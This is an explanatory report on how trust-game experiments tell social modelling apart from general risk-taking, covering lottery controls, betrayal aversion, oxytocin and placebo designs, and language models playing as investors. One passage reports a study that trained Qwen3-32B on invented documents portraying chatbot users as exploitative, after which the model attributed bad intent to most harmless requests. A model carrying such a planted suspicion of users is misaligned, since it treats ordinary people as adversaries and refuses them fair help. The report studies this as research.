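# Telling social modelling apart from general risk-taking in AI trust decisions

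## Why can trust be mistaken for a willingness to take risks?

Economists use the trust game to measure how far one person will rely on another. One player, the investor (called the "trustor" or "sender" in some papers), starts with some money and may send any part of it to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much, if any, to give back. Researchers commonly treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. In recent years they have also put language models in the investor's role and interpreted the models' transfers in the same way. But sending money to a stranger is also a gamble, so a person who enjoys gambling may send it without thinking the stranger is trustworthy.

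### One round of the game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the game in 1995. In their version, both players start with $10, play once, and never learn who the other is. Suppose the investor sends $5. The trustee receives $15 and now has $25. If the trustee returns $7, the investor finishes with $12 and the trustee with $18, so both gain. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor finishes with $5 and the trustee with $25. Some later versions give the trustee no starting money, so the trustee would finish with $8 or $15 instead, while the investor's amounts would stay the same.

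A trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. People rarely play that way. In the original experiment, 30 of 32 investors sent something, $5.16 on average, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics. Transfers of $5 brought back $7.17 on average, close to the better outcome above. But sending money was risky because returns varied widely. Of the 28 investors who sent more than $1, twelve got back more than they had sent and another twelve got back a dollar or nothing.

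### One number, several causes

Beliefs about the trustee come closest to what most people mean by trust. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, treats trust as inherently a matter of beliefs about another agent's behaviour. Fehr (2009), in *On the Economics and Biology of Trust*, prefers to define it as an act, and illustrates the difference with a simplified game. An investor either keeps $10 or sends it to a trustee, getting back $15 if the trustee is fair and $8 if the trustee is greedy. Person A thinks there is a 30% chance that the trustee is fair and sends the money, while person B thinks the chance is 40% and keeps hers. On Fehr's definition A trusts and B does not, although B has the higher opinion of the trustee. By B's own estimate, sending the money would return $10.80 on average, so something other than her beliefs made her keep the certain $10.

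The amount an investor sends in a trust game may depend on her attitude to risk, meaning how she weighs an uncertain outcome against a certain one with the same expected value (each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, then added up). Schechter (2005), in *Traditional Trust Measurement and the Risk Confound*, describes two investors who both believe that half of all trustees will return double the transfer and the other half will return only half of it. They are equally trusting, but the more risk-averse investor sends less and so appears less trusting. Willingness to take risks can also be mistaken for trust. Schechter cites work by Dean Karlan in Peru, where people who sent more in the trust game also saved less and were more likely to default on their microfinance loans. Karlan concluded that these apparently trusting people might just be more willing to take risks.

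Schechter's data from 188 players in fifteen Paraguayan villages show how a difference in risk-taking can look like a difference in trust. Men sent about 580 guaranies more than comparable women, against an average transfer of about 3,700. When Schechter controlled for how much each player would bet on the roll of a die, the gap fell to about 360 and was no longer statistically significant. She attributes the original gap to women's greater aversion to risk. But the estimate fell by only about a third, and the sample is too small to rule out a real difference in trust.

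Researchers disagree about how large the confusion is in practice. Chetty (2017), in *An experimental analysis of the risk-trust confound*, found that risk preferences predicted trusting decisions. Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues, in *Trust and risk revisited*, see no clear evidence in the wider literature that people's choices between lotteries correlate with their readiness to trust. They suspect that the measurements are at fault, because trusting means giving up control to a human and choosing a lottery does not.

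Traditional decision theory holds that, with the same payoffs and probabilities, it should not matter whether a person or a chance device settles the outcome. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) summarise this view in *Betrayal Aversion* as "a risk is a risk is a risk". Their experiments in six countries found that people are generally less willing to take the risk when a person settles the outcome. They call this betrayal aversion and explain it as a psychological loss on top of the lost money. It lowers transfers, so an investor may expect decent treatment from most people and still send little, because betrayal by the others would hurt.

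Generosity has the opposite effect, because an investor may want the trustee to have some money. Economists measure this motive with the dictator game, in which one player can give money and the other can't return any. Cox ran a version that kept the $10 endowments and the tripling. Nineteen of his 30 givers gave something, and the average gift was $3.63. In the ordinary trust game, a separate group of 32 investors sent an average of $5.97. Only the $2.34 difference is evidence of trust in Cox's sense. Fehr warns that this difference may understate trust, since a game with no possible return may make people feel more charitable than they would in the trust game.

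An investor might also send money only to increase the pair's combined holdings. Every dollar sent becomes three, so a full transfer raises the total from $20 to $40 whatever the trustee does. Cox's dictator game does not separate this motive from generosity, because gifts are tripled in that game too.

These other motives are common. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment by Nava Ashraf and colleagues in which only 36% of the 159 investors who sent money expected to get back more than they had sent. The rest had some reason other than profit. Even so, differences in what investors expected back accounted for most of the variation in how much they sent, so beliefs mattered a great deal even though most of these investors were not trying to make money.

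### The decision as a sum

An investor who cares only about her own money will choose the transfer s that gives the highest expected utility:

EU(s) = Σ p(r | s) × u(10 − s + r)

The sum runs over every amount r that the trustee might return. The term p(r | s) is the probability the investor gives to that return after sending s, and u converts her final dollars into utility, meaning how much that outcome is worth to her. If u is a straight line, only expected value counts. If u flattens as the money grows, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and she is risk-averse. Her beliefs are therefore in p and her attitude to risk is in the shape of u. The remaining motives need extra terms inside the sum, of which a crude version is:

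g × (10 + 3s − r) + t × (20 + 2s) − b × max(0, s − r)

The weight she puts on the trustee's final holdings is g, the weight she puts on the joint total is t, and the pain she feels for each dollar by which a person lets her down is b. In the dictator game, r is always zero and nobody can betray anyone, so p and b drop out, while g and t remain. In the trust game, all five matter, but the experimenter observes only s.

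Two imaginary investors show how much this can hide. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that trustees either return double the transfer or return nothing, and set g, t and b to zero. Ines is very cautious (her utility from x dollars is −1/x) but thinks highly of people, and puts the chance of a doubled return at 90%. Piet is only mildly cautious (his utility is √x) and puts the chance at about 63%. The best transfer is the one at which

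p / (1 − p) = ((10 + s) / (10 − s))^k

where k measures caution and equals 2 for Ines and ½ for Piet. When s is 5 the fraction on the right is 3. Ines therefore needs odds of 9 to 1 to send $5, and Piet needs odds of about 1.7 to 1, which are exactly the odds each of them believes in. Both send $5. An experimenter who takes the transfer as the measure of trust will record them as equally trusting.

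### Social modelling and its rival

Social modelling means forming and using expectations about another agent's aims, choices or reactions. This functional definition requires that information about the other agent changes the subject's behaviour in a direction that fits what the information implies about that agent. It does not require warmth, sympathy or inner experience. General risk behaviour is how readily a subject accepts uncertain outcomes, whatever their source. It is a rival explanation of the transfer because the investor could be accepting a gamble with a spread of possible payoffs, without considering the trustee as an agent. Economists have tried to separate the two by replacing the trustee with a lottery that has the same odds.

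Social modelling and risk attitude are rival explanations for a given transfer, but one subject can both model others and have an attitude to risk. Ines has a definite, favourable view of trustees, and she hates risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* describes a similar combination created deliberately in a language model. In this 2026 study, agents running on Llama-3.3-70B foraged for rewards in places where a predator might catch them, and the richer places were more dangerous. The researchers gave the agents personas ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, and checked on solo trials that the agents' choices followed the personas. Then they paired the agents, and each had to predict its partner's choice before making its own. An agent can thus have an assigned risk attitude and forecast its partner's choice in the same trial, though the set-up alone does not establish that the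 forecast affected its own choice. So evidence that a model is risk-averse does not rule out social modelling, and risk attitude may still affect how much a model sends even if it forecasts its partner's behaviour.

### What a language model does when it plays

A language model plays the trust game by reading the rules as text and writing how many imaginary dollars it will send. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), the prompt gives the model a persona, tells it that it is the investor, lists the whole-dollar amounts it may send and asks for a number. In *Social Priors* (2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson give the model $10 and ask how much it will send. In a separate call, they ask how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10. The spread of answers depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of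 each word. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* set it close to zero so that results would repeat, while other researchers set it to 1 to get variety.

Researchers can ask a model what it believes about a trustee without asking it to gamble. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) told models to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher, showed them what five earlier trustees had received and returned, and asked what fraction the next one would give back. The answer is a forecast, with nothing staked on it. A transfer is more ambiguous because, as when humans play the game, it can reflect willingness to take risks as well as belief about the trustee.

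Early work on models mostly treated the amount sent as a measure of trust. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted a model as showing trust if it sent a positive amount within its budget and its written reasoning made sense of the amount. They also ran the dictator game, in which the trustee cannot repay. GPT-4, then a leading model, sent $6.9 on average when the trustee could repay and $6.3 when the trustee could not. If we subtract the second amount from the first, as Cox did, $0.6 is left for the expectation of a return. This is about a quarter of the figure for Cox's human subjects, although GPT-4 sent more than they did in both games. Most of the money that looked like evidence of trust was money GPT-4 would have sent even without any chance of repayment.

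The reasons models write do not settle whether they sent money out of trust. One GPT-4 persona that gave away all $10 mentioned trusting the other player, but also a chance "to add what I can to someone else's life", which is a motive for a gift. More generally, *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of models in a group-contribution game, cites earlier research that found models' explanations to be an unreliable guide to their final decisions. A model may therefore write about its faith in people when something else led to the transfer.

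### Why the difference matters

Ines and Piet both send $5, but they respond differently to reliable information about trustees. If they learn that 63% of trustees return double, Ines cuts her transfer to less than $1.50 and Piet still sends $5. If they learn instead that the figure is 90%, Ines still sends $5 and Piet sends nearly everything. Anyone who had recorded them as equally trusting would have predicted neither change.

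Trust can also be mistaken for risk-taking in AI systems that hand work to other agents, bargain with them or act on what users tell them. Yan and colleagues describe delegation as voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about the other party. An agent that treats delegation as a cautious gamble and one that considers its partner's motives may delegate equally often, yet react differently to news about the partner. Both will respond to a record of payouts, because past results help in estimating the odds. Suppose a partner has dealt honestly in ten small transactions and now asks for a large one. The first agent counts ten good results out of ten, while the second asks whether the partner was honest only because it had little to gain from cheating on small sums. In a negotiation, the second agent would ask whether an early concession is meant to lure it into a worse deal. If a user claimed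 to be a nurse, it would ask whether someone with other aims would say the same thing.

The two problems also need different remedies. If a system relies on others too readily because it accepts every kind of uncertainty too readily, its developers can make it more cautious in general, but that won't correct a mistaken view of the people it deals with. Kumar and colleagues deliberately created such a view. They trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on sets of invented documents, one of which presented users of AI chatbots as mostly out to exploit others. The copies trained on that set attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models, and revised that judgement less when shown the user's earlier requests.

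## How does a lottery control separate trust from risk-taking in people?

Economists separate trust from risk-taking by comparing two versions of the same gamble. A trustee decides the outcome in one version, and a chance device decides it in the other, which is called the lottery control. If people treat the two versions differently and nothing else about the gamble has changed, the difference must come from depending on a person. Keeping everything else the same is hard, and two well-known experiments that tried to do so reached opposite results.

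### A sure $10 or a gamble

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) built a control that several later experiments copied. They reduced the trust game to a single choice. The investor could take a sure $10, which also gave the other player $10, or take a risk. If the risk paid off, both players got $15. If it did not, she got $8 and the other player got $22.

The 145 participants were students, and each took part in only one of three conditions. In the simplest, 25 people played alone, and a marble drawn from an urn determined whether they got $15 or $8. Another 29 faced the same draw, but each was paired with a recipient who made no decisions and received $10, $15 or $22. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this version the risky dictator game. In the trust game, 31 investors were each paired with a trustee, who chose between $15 for both players and $8 for the investor with $22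 for the trustee.

The experimenters asked each person for her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of the good outcome at which she would take the gamble. They then compared her answer with the real probability, which she did not know when she answered. She got the gamble if the real probability was at least as high as her minimum, and the sure $10 otherwise.

In the trust game, the real probability was the share of trustees in the session who had chosen $15 for both. Nine of the 31 trustees did so, or 29%. Bohnet and Zeckhauser ran the trust game first so they could give the other two conditions the same odds, with 29 white marbles in an urn of 100. They wrote the figure on a slip of paper, sealed it in an envelope and taped the envelope to the blackboard.

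This procedure rewards an honest answer. Suppose the lowest chance an investor would accept is 40%. If she writes 60% and the actual chance turns out to be 50%, she misses a gamble she wanted. If she writes 20% and the actual chance is 30%, she has to take a gamble she did not want. Her answer cannot change the odds, so she gains nothing by writing anything other than 40%.

A player who cares only about her own money, and only about its average, will accept the gamble once it is worth at least $10:

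15p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 7p = 10, so p = 2/7, or about 0.29

After trying out payoffs in classrooms, Bohnet and Zeckhauser chose them so that about this share of trustees would be trustworthy. The gamble at the real odds was therefore worth almost exactly as much as the sure payment. The answers in the three conditions were as follows.

| Condition | What decides the outcome | Does a second person receive money? | Mean minimum probability | Median |
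|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery alone | A marble | No | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Lottery with passive recipient | A marble | Yes | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | A trustee | Yes | 0.54 | 0.50 |

People who played alone demanded 0.08 more than the break-even point, which measures their aversion to risk. Adding a passive recipient lowered the average demand by 0.05, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Generosity can make the gamble more attractive, since the recipient gains whatever happens, but a dislike of ending up with $8 while someone else has $22 can make it less attractive. Replacing the marble with a trustee raised the average demand by 0.22. Nobody's payoffs had changed, so Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this increase to the prospect of betrayal.

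A little algebra shows how large the cost of betrayal would have to be. Let the bad outcome of the lottery be worth 0 to the player and the good outcome 1, and let the sure payment be worth s, somewhere in between. Her minimum probability in the lottery is then simply s. If betrayal makes the bad outcome worse by an amount b, her minimum in the trust game, m, must satisfy

m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−b) = s, so m = (s + b) / (1 + b)

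For someone who gave the average answers of 0.32 and 0.54, b is about 0.48, so betrayal would make the bad outcome worse by nearly half the difference between getting $15 and getting $8.

The gap does not measure how well people expect trustees to behave. A minimum acceptable probability is a cut-off, so in theory an investor should name the same figure whether she thinks 10% or 90% of trustees are honest. An investor could carefully forecast her trustee's choice, treat that forecast like the odds of an urn, and show no gap, so the absence of a gap would not rule out social modelling. Bohnet and colleagues reason the same way about Brazil, which had the smallest gap of their six countries even though surveys find very low trust there. Brazilians may have low expectations of strangers, which this procedure does not measure.

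### How solid is the gap?

The gap averaged 0.15 across those six countries, ranging from 0.08 in Brazil to 0.25 in Oman. It was statistically significant everywhere except Brazil and China. Aversion to depending on a person therefore seems fairly widespread, at least among students who answer this kind of question.

It is less certain that fear of betrayal explains this gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that people might dislike giving up control, judging a stranger's character, or judging it wrongly. Some might be uncomfortable earning money through another person's kindness. The minimum probabilities cannot distinguish these explanations, because each would make people demand better odds. They favour betrayal because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had taken a generous wage and then shirked. That is good evidence that people resent betrayal once it has happened,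 but weaker evidence that fear of it produced the gap.

People also vary widely around the average. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) gave the trust game and the lottery with a passive recipient to the same 56 students. About 45% demanded better odds from a trustee than from chance, 32% demanded better odds from chance, and 23% treated the two alike. The average gap was only 4.1 percentage points, because gaps of more than 20 points in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Some of this variation may be carelessness, since any difference, however small, was counted as a preference. But another 71 people did the task once with gains and once with losses, and those who showed a larger gap in one tended to show a larger gap in the other, so the variation can't all be noise.

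The average gap may have been smaller here because of how the study was run. These students had already played repeated trust games, and Aimone and colleagues suspect that the experience made them less afraid of being let down. The students also answered both questions in one sitting, which Bohnet and colleagues had deliberately avoided because people in their pilot studies tended to anchor on whichever game came first.

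### When people prefer the person

In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011), each investor had $5 and could keep it or hand it to a trustee. If she handed it over, it became $20, and the trustee either returned $10 or kept everything. The investor also decided whether to bet $5 on a draw from an urn, which would pay her $10 or nothing.

A few weeks before telling investors their odds, the researchers asked 77 students at Cornell University what they would do as trustees, and 48 chose to return the $10. The researchers then sorted the students into groups so that they could truthfully tell 35 investors that they had a 46% chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, and 40 others that they had an 80% chance. The urn had the same odds. Investors break even at 50%, because a 50% chance of $10 is worth $5. The risk was therefore slightly unfavourable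 at 46%, with an average return of $4.60, and very favourable at 80%.

| Chance of getting $10 | Took the risk with a person | Took the risk with the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 70.0% | 77.5% |

At the poor odds, nearly twice as many people took the risk with a person as with the urn, the opposite of what betrayal aversion predicts. At the good odds, the difference was not significant. Decisions to trust depended much less on the odds than decisions to bet did. The higher chance of success raised betting on the urn by 49 percentage points but trust by only 16, and with so few investors even that increase could have been chance.

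Some people who refuse a poor bet will hand the same money to a stranger at the same poor odds. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, attribute this to social obligation. Keeping the $5 implies that the trustee is someone who would cheat, and people find it rude to imply this even about a stranger they will never meet. This obligation is absent when the bet is a draw from an urn, because there is no one to insult.

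One experiment took the decision away from the trustee, who had to flip a coin to determine whether to return the money. The share of people who trusted fell from 67% to 44%, although the coin slightly improved their odds of getting money back. Participants also rated keeping the money themselves as less rude with the coin, and the change in these ratings statistically accounted for the fall in trust. The fall is stronger evidence than the ratings, since people may adjust their ratings to fit a choice they have already made. Betrayal aversion does not easily explain the fall either, because it would lead people to prefer the coin.

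Other findings fit this account. In earlier work by the same group, 41% of the people who trusted said they did not want to or were ambivalent about it, while only 18% said they should not or were ambivalent about whether they *should*. Unease at the thought of withholding the money explained about 13% of the variation in trust, compared with 9% for the expected chance of repayment and 0.3% for willingness to gamble. Making the decision completely private did not reduce trust, so people were probably not trying to impress anyone.

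An investor who sends money out of obligation may have some idea of how the trustee would react to a refusal, but she does not necessarily expect to get the money back. Therefore, if investors take risks more often with a person than with a lottery, this does not prove that they view that person favourably.

### Can both results be right?

Fetchenhauer and Dunning think the two studies' results can be reconciled because each team asked its investors a different question. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's investors stated the terms on which they would trust someone from a pool of trustees. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's investors each had a specific partner, identified by a four-digit code on the questionnaire, and had to say yes or no to trusting that person. On this view, people dislike being betrayed and will avoid the risk if they can set their terms beforehand, but once they face a specific person,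 they dislike refusing even more.

Some evidence supports the part about a specific partner. In another of the group's experiments, over 60% of investors handed over their money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35% when they were told they would get one only after handing it over. Both groups answered a yes-or-no question, however, so the comparison does not show that naming a probability also makes people warier.

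The payoffs differed too. If the investor kept her money, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustees received $10, while Fetchenhauer and Dunning's received nothing. People may have trusted more in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's later experiment because keeping everything felt selfish. Fetchenhauer and Dunning looked for this effect in other researchers' data on gambles that affected a second person. In those data, 46% of people gambled when playing safe would leave the other person with nothing, and 48% when it would leave the two with equal amounts. Chance decided the outcomes of those gambles, so they are only indirect evidence about trust. More directly, Dunning and colleagues report that trust does not fall when the trustee starts with as much money as the investor.

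Investors also don't seem to have been motivated only by turning $5 into $20. The same researchers compared a trust game with two coin flips for the same stakes, one of which also paid a second person whatever a trustee would have received. In the trust game, 57% of people trusted, while 25% took the plain coin flip and 28% took the one that also paid someone else.

A difference in odds is unlikely to explain why people favoured the lottery in one experiment and the person in the other, because the odds were similarly unattractive in both. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the real odds were almost exactly break-even. About half of the lottery players were willing to accept such odds, while the typical investor in the trust game required at least 0.50. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game, the odds of 46% were just below break-even, and people preferred the person to the lottery.

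That leaves the form of the question as the most plausible explanation, which is a problem for the method. In standard decision theory, someone whose minimum acceptable probability is 40% must accept an offer at 46%. If people do not, the minimum they name depends partly on how the experimenter asked for it. Aimone and colleagues' procedure falls between asking for a minimum and making a single offer. Their participants gave yes-or-no answers, but to a list of 19 possible odds and without a known partner, and the average gap was small. A proper test would keep the payoffs and the partner the same and change only the question. Until someone runs that test, researchers cannot treat a preference for either the lottery or the person as the defining sign of trust.

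### Do people who gamble also trust?

A lottery control usually compares the average amounts that two groups send. These averages could match even if different kinds of people sent the most in each group, so researchers have also asked whether people who take more risks with lotteries trust more.

Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, measured each participant's attitude to risk and had them play a version of the trust game. Half did the risk task first, and half played the game first. The risk task was a standard one that Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002, with ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays €2.00 or €1.60, and a riskier one, which pays €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff will take the safer lottery four times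 and then switch to the riskier one, while a cautious person will switch later.

Each of the 204 investors had 10 units of money and played one of four versions of the ordinary trust game, in which any amount the investor sends is tripled. Two versions had a human trustee, and in one of these the investor saw what earlier trustees had returned. In the other two, a computer drew the return from those earlier results. One of these had no second person, and the other had a passive recipient who received whatever the computer did not send back.

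Risk-seeking investors sent more to the computer than risk-averse investors did. With no second person, 90% of the risk-seeking investors sent at least 4 units, compared with 63% of the risk-averse. With a passive recipient, the figures were 100% and 57%. The researchers found no reliable pattern when the trustee was human. The passive recipient made no detectable difference to how much people sent to the computer, which agrees with Bohnet and Zeckhauser's result.

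These findings are less decisive than they look. Only six people in the version with the computer and a recipient were risk-seeking. The researchers found no simple correlation between the lottery task and transfers in any version, and the pattern appeared only when they sorted people into three types. In the trust game without information, 7 of the 18 risk-averse investors sent nothing, compared with 4 of the other 30, so the study could have missed a modest link between risk and trust.

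Aimone and colleagues provide a better test because each of their participants answered both versions. Participants' choices in a separate lottery task predicted the minimum odds they would accept when chance decided the outcome, but not when a trustee did. The difference between these two relationships was statistically significant.

Fairley and colleagues think that risk attitudes matter for trust, but that lotteries are the wrong way to measure them. They designed a "risky trust game" in which each of 92 investors had four possible trustees and would meet one of them at random. A trustee either kept the tripled transfer or returned half of it. The investor decided how many of her 10 tokens to send if none of the four was trustworthy, if one was, and so on up to all four. The trustees' real choices then determined which of her five decisions counted. She therefore knew the exact odds for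 each decision, but a person still decided the outcome.

For each token sent, the investor gained half a token if the trustee was trustworthy and lost one if not, so sending tokens broke even on average when the chance of a trustworthy trustee was two in three. An investor who cared only about average earnings would send nothing when two or fewer of the four trustees were trustworthy, and everything when three or four were. Real investors responded more gradually, sending an average of 1.0, 1.8, 3.5, 6.3 and 8.6 tokens as the number of trustworthy trustees rose from zero to four.

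The researchers used the five decisions to estimate how much risk each person would accept. In a standard trust game with unknown odds, the third of people who accepted the most risk sent nearly 4 tokens more than the third who accepted the least. The participants' choices in Holt and Laury's lottery task predicted neither their trust nor their behaviour in the risky trust game.

Fairley and colleagues conclude that people's attitude to risk explains trust when that attitude is measured in a setting where another person decides the outcome. But such a measure also picks up generosity, obligation and fear of betrayal. Attitude to risk cannot explain why about 30% of their investors sent something even when they knew that all four trustees would keep it. The risky trust game is very useful for removing uncertainty about the odds, but it cannot separate trust from general risk behaviour because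 it still involves a trustee.

Sonsino, Shifrin and Lahav (2017), in *Disentangling trust from risk-taking*, instead fitted the lottery to each person's beliefs. Their 110 business students could invest up to 100 units with a trustee who chose one of two rates of return. In one game, each unit invested came back as either 0.9 or 1.8. The students later estimated how likely trustees were to choose each rate. Each student then faced a lottery that paid the same two rates with the probabilities that student had given. The researchers put other tasks in between to hide the connection.

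The students invested the same amount on average, 47 units, in the trust games and the lotteries, but an improvement in the expected return raised investment about three to four times as much in the lotteries. Comparing only the averages would have missed this difference. The students invested more in the trust games than in the lotteries when they expected poor returns, and less when they expected good ones.

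This cost them money by their own estimates. If X is the investment and R the return a student expects per unit, she can expect to finish with (100 − X) + X × R. This averaged 102.6 units for the trust games and 108.2 for the lotteries, so students lost about 5% of their expected payoff when they dealt with a person. They lost it by adjusting too little to their own forecasts, not by knowingly accepting a lower payoff. Generosity is an unlikely cause, because the pattern was just as strong among the 50 students who almost always chose the lower return when they played as trustees.

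Part of the difference may come from how beliefs were measured. A student's stated 40% is only a rough record of what she believed when she decided whether to trust, while the lottery used exactly 40%. That imprecision alone would make trust look less sensitive to beliefs. In two further games, the researchers avoided the problem by showing everyone the actual distribution of returns. Investments still varied less in the trust game than in the lottery, but the difference was no longer significant. However, Fetchenhauer and Dunning also told people the odds and still found that trust responded to them less than gambling did.

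In those two further games, the distribution was fixed, so optimism about trustees could no longer make the same people invest more in both tasks. Investments in the lottery and the trust game still had correlations of 0.46 and 0.51, much stronger than the link that most studies find with a general lottery task. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found a correlation of 0.24 between betting on their urn and trusting, and calculated about the same figure from Schechter's data in Paraguay. According to Sonsino and colleagues' literature review, three studies that used Holt and Laury's task found no correlation with trust, while a larger one did. Some people may have invested similar amounts in the lottery and the trust game only because the tasks looked alike. Even so, risk attitude probably affects trust, and lotteries that are unlike the trust game tend to fail to detect this effect.

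### What a control has to match

Payoffs are the easiest thing to match, but researchers have often neglected them. In Holt and Laury's task, the worst outcome is a gain of €0.10, and participants don't give up money they already have. In the trust game, an investor may lose everything she sends. If she behaves differently in the two tasks, the reason may be the size of the stakes or the possibility of loss rather than the trustee. The lottery control should therefore offer the same sure option, good outcome and bad outcome as the trust game.

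The lottery must also match the odds of every possible return in the trust game. Trusting someone who may send back anything from nothing to the full tripled amount is a different gamble from a coin flip with the same average return. Houser and colleagues matched the odds by having the computer draw from returns that real trustees had made.

The lottery and trust versions should match in what people know about the odds, as well as in the odds themselves. Fairley and colleagues argue that neither of the earlier designs achieved this. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's lottery players knew only that the experimenters had fixed the probability in advance, while their investors knew that it depended on how many trustees were honest. Houser and colleagues showed investors what past trustees had done, but could not promise that the present ones would do the same. In both experiments, investors could still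 form their own views of the odds. Bohnet and colleagues reply that a minimum acceptable probability should not depend on such beliefs. But when people choose an amount or answer yes or no, their decisions do depend on what they think the odds are. Telling people the true odds in both versions solves the problem, as long as they believe what they are told.

Finally, the lottery control should include a passive recipient who gets the same payoffs as the trustee would. Without one, replacing the person with a lottery removes both the trustee's decision and the trustee's gain. Removing the recipient has mattered surprisingly little in human experiments, but researchers learned this by testing it, and they cannot assume the same of AI models. GPT-4 sent almost as much in the dictator game as in the trust game. If a lottery control for such a model had no recipient, its transfers might fall just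 because there was nobody to give money to.

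## What does a placebo add, and what did the oxytocin experiments show?

A lottery control shows whether people treat a person differently from a chance device, but it is not enough to show whether a drug or other treatment makes people more trusting. People who take a drug may behave differently only because they expect it to do something. Researchers guard against this with a placebo, a sham treatment that matches the real one except for the ingredient under test.

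In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) combined a placebo with a lottery control to test oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding and, in other mammals, in forming attachments. They reported that a nasal spray of oxytocin made men trust strangers more without making them gamble more. Later studies have supported only a narrower version of the claim about trust, and few checked the claim about gambling.

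### What expectation alone can do

*The neuroscience of placebo effects* (Wager and Atlas, 2015) defines placebo effects as benefits that come from people's responses to the context of a treatment, not from the drug's own action. With a nasal spray, that context includes the smell, the instructions, the wait for the spray to work and anything people have heard about the drug.

The context of receiving a treatment can raise trust by itself. In *Placebo treatment facilitates social trust and approach behavior*, Yan, Yong and colleagues (2018) had people read about oxytocin's social benefits, gave them a saline spray that they believed was oxytocin, then had them play the trust game as investors. In control sessions, the same people either read the text without getting the supposed oxytocin or read about robots instead, and they sent about 7 tokens in each. Across this experiment and a repeat,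 with 60 people in total, the sham oxytocin raised transfers by an average of 1.8 tokens. Reading about oxytocin was not enough to raise transfers, since among 187 other people, those who had only read about it sent no more than those who had only read about robots.

According to Yan, Yong and colleagues, the placebo can have as strong an effect as real oxytocin. A study comparing oxytocin with no treatment could therefore find a large effect even if the hormone did nothing. The extra 1.8 tokens may not all reflect trust. The researchers measured transfers and how close people like to be to others, but not gambling, so they can't rule out that believing in the spray made people bolder in general.

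Results can also depend on whether the experimenters know who received the placebo. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) describes a study in which 60 people answered questions about their sexual habits and fantasies, then handed in their answers in an envelope they could seal and tape. In the oxytocin group, 7% did both, compared with 80% of the placebo group. But the experimenter knew who had taken which spray. The original researchers later repeated the study twice as a double-blind experiment, in which neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received oxytocin, and found no effect.

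A placebo gives both groups the same reason to expect an effect. Expectation can still affect both groups, but its effect should cancel out when researchers compare them. To measure the effect of expectation itself, researchers can vary what people believe separately from what the spray contains. *Endogenous Testosterone and Exogenous Oxytocin Modulate Attentional Processing of Infant Faces* describes such an experiment with 38 women. Half took oxytocin and half took a placebo, and within each group the label an assistant handed over sometimes read "oxytocin" and sometimes "empty compound".

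### Two controls, four groups

Even a perfect placebo cannot separate trust from risk-taking. Nave and colleagues note that oxytocin may reduce anxiety, which could make people readier to take risks of every kind. In a double-blind trust game, this would look like an increase in trust. The solution is to compare the treatment with the placebo twice, once in the trust game and once in the lottery control. That takes four groups:

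| | Trust game | Lottery control |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A | C |
| Placebo | B | D |

If the letters stand for average transfers, A − B is the treatment's effect on what people send to a person, and C − D is its effect on what they stake on chance. The interaction effect is the difference between the two:

interaction effect = (A − B) − (C − D)

A treatment that only makes the investor more willing to take risks will raise A and C by similar amounts, so the interaction effect will be close to zero. If it makes her think better of trustees, or makes betrayal hurt less, it will raise only A. If it makes her more generous, it will raise both A and C when the lottery has a passive recipient, but only A when it has none.

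The same design works for treatments other than drugs. In *The neural circuitry of affect-induced distortions of trust*, Engelmann, Meyer and colleagues (2019) put 41 people under threat of electric shock while they decided how much to invest in another person or in a lottery.

### The 2005 experiment

Kosfeld and colleagues recruited healthy male students in Zurich. In their trust game, both players started with 12 units of money, and the investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, which the experimenters tripled. Fifty minutes before the game, each man sprayed three puffs of either oxytocin or a placebo into each nostril. The placebo contained everything in the oxytocin spray except the hormone. The experiment was double-blind, but all the men knew it concerned a hormone's effect on decisions. Each investor made four decisions, each with a different anonymous trustee, and did not find out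 how much the trustees had returned until the end.

In the lottery control, which Kosfeld and colleagues call the risk experiment, a separate group of men sent their money to a "project" instead of a trustee. A random mechanism determined the returns, with the same odds that the real trustees' decisions had produced. The average transfers are below, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals varied) in brackets.

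| | Trust game | Risk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin | 9.6 (2.8), 29 men | 7.5 (3.3), 31 men |
| Placebo | 8.1 (3.1), 29 men | 7.5 (3.4), 30 men |
| Difference | 1.5 | 0.0 |

In the trust game, 45% of the oxytocin group sent the maximum, compared with 21% of the placebo group. In the risk experiment, only 10% of the men who had taken oxytocin did so.

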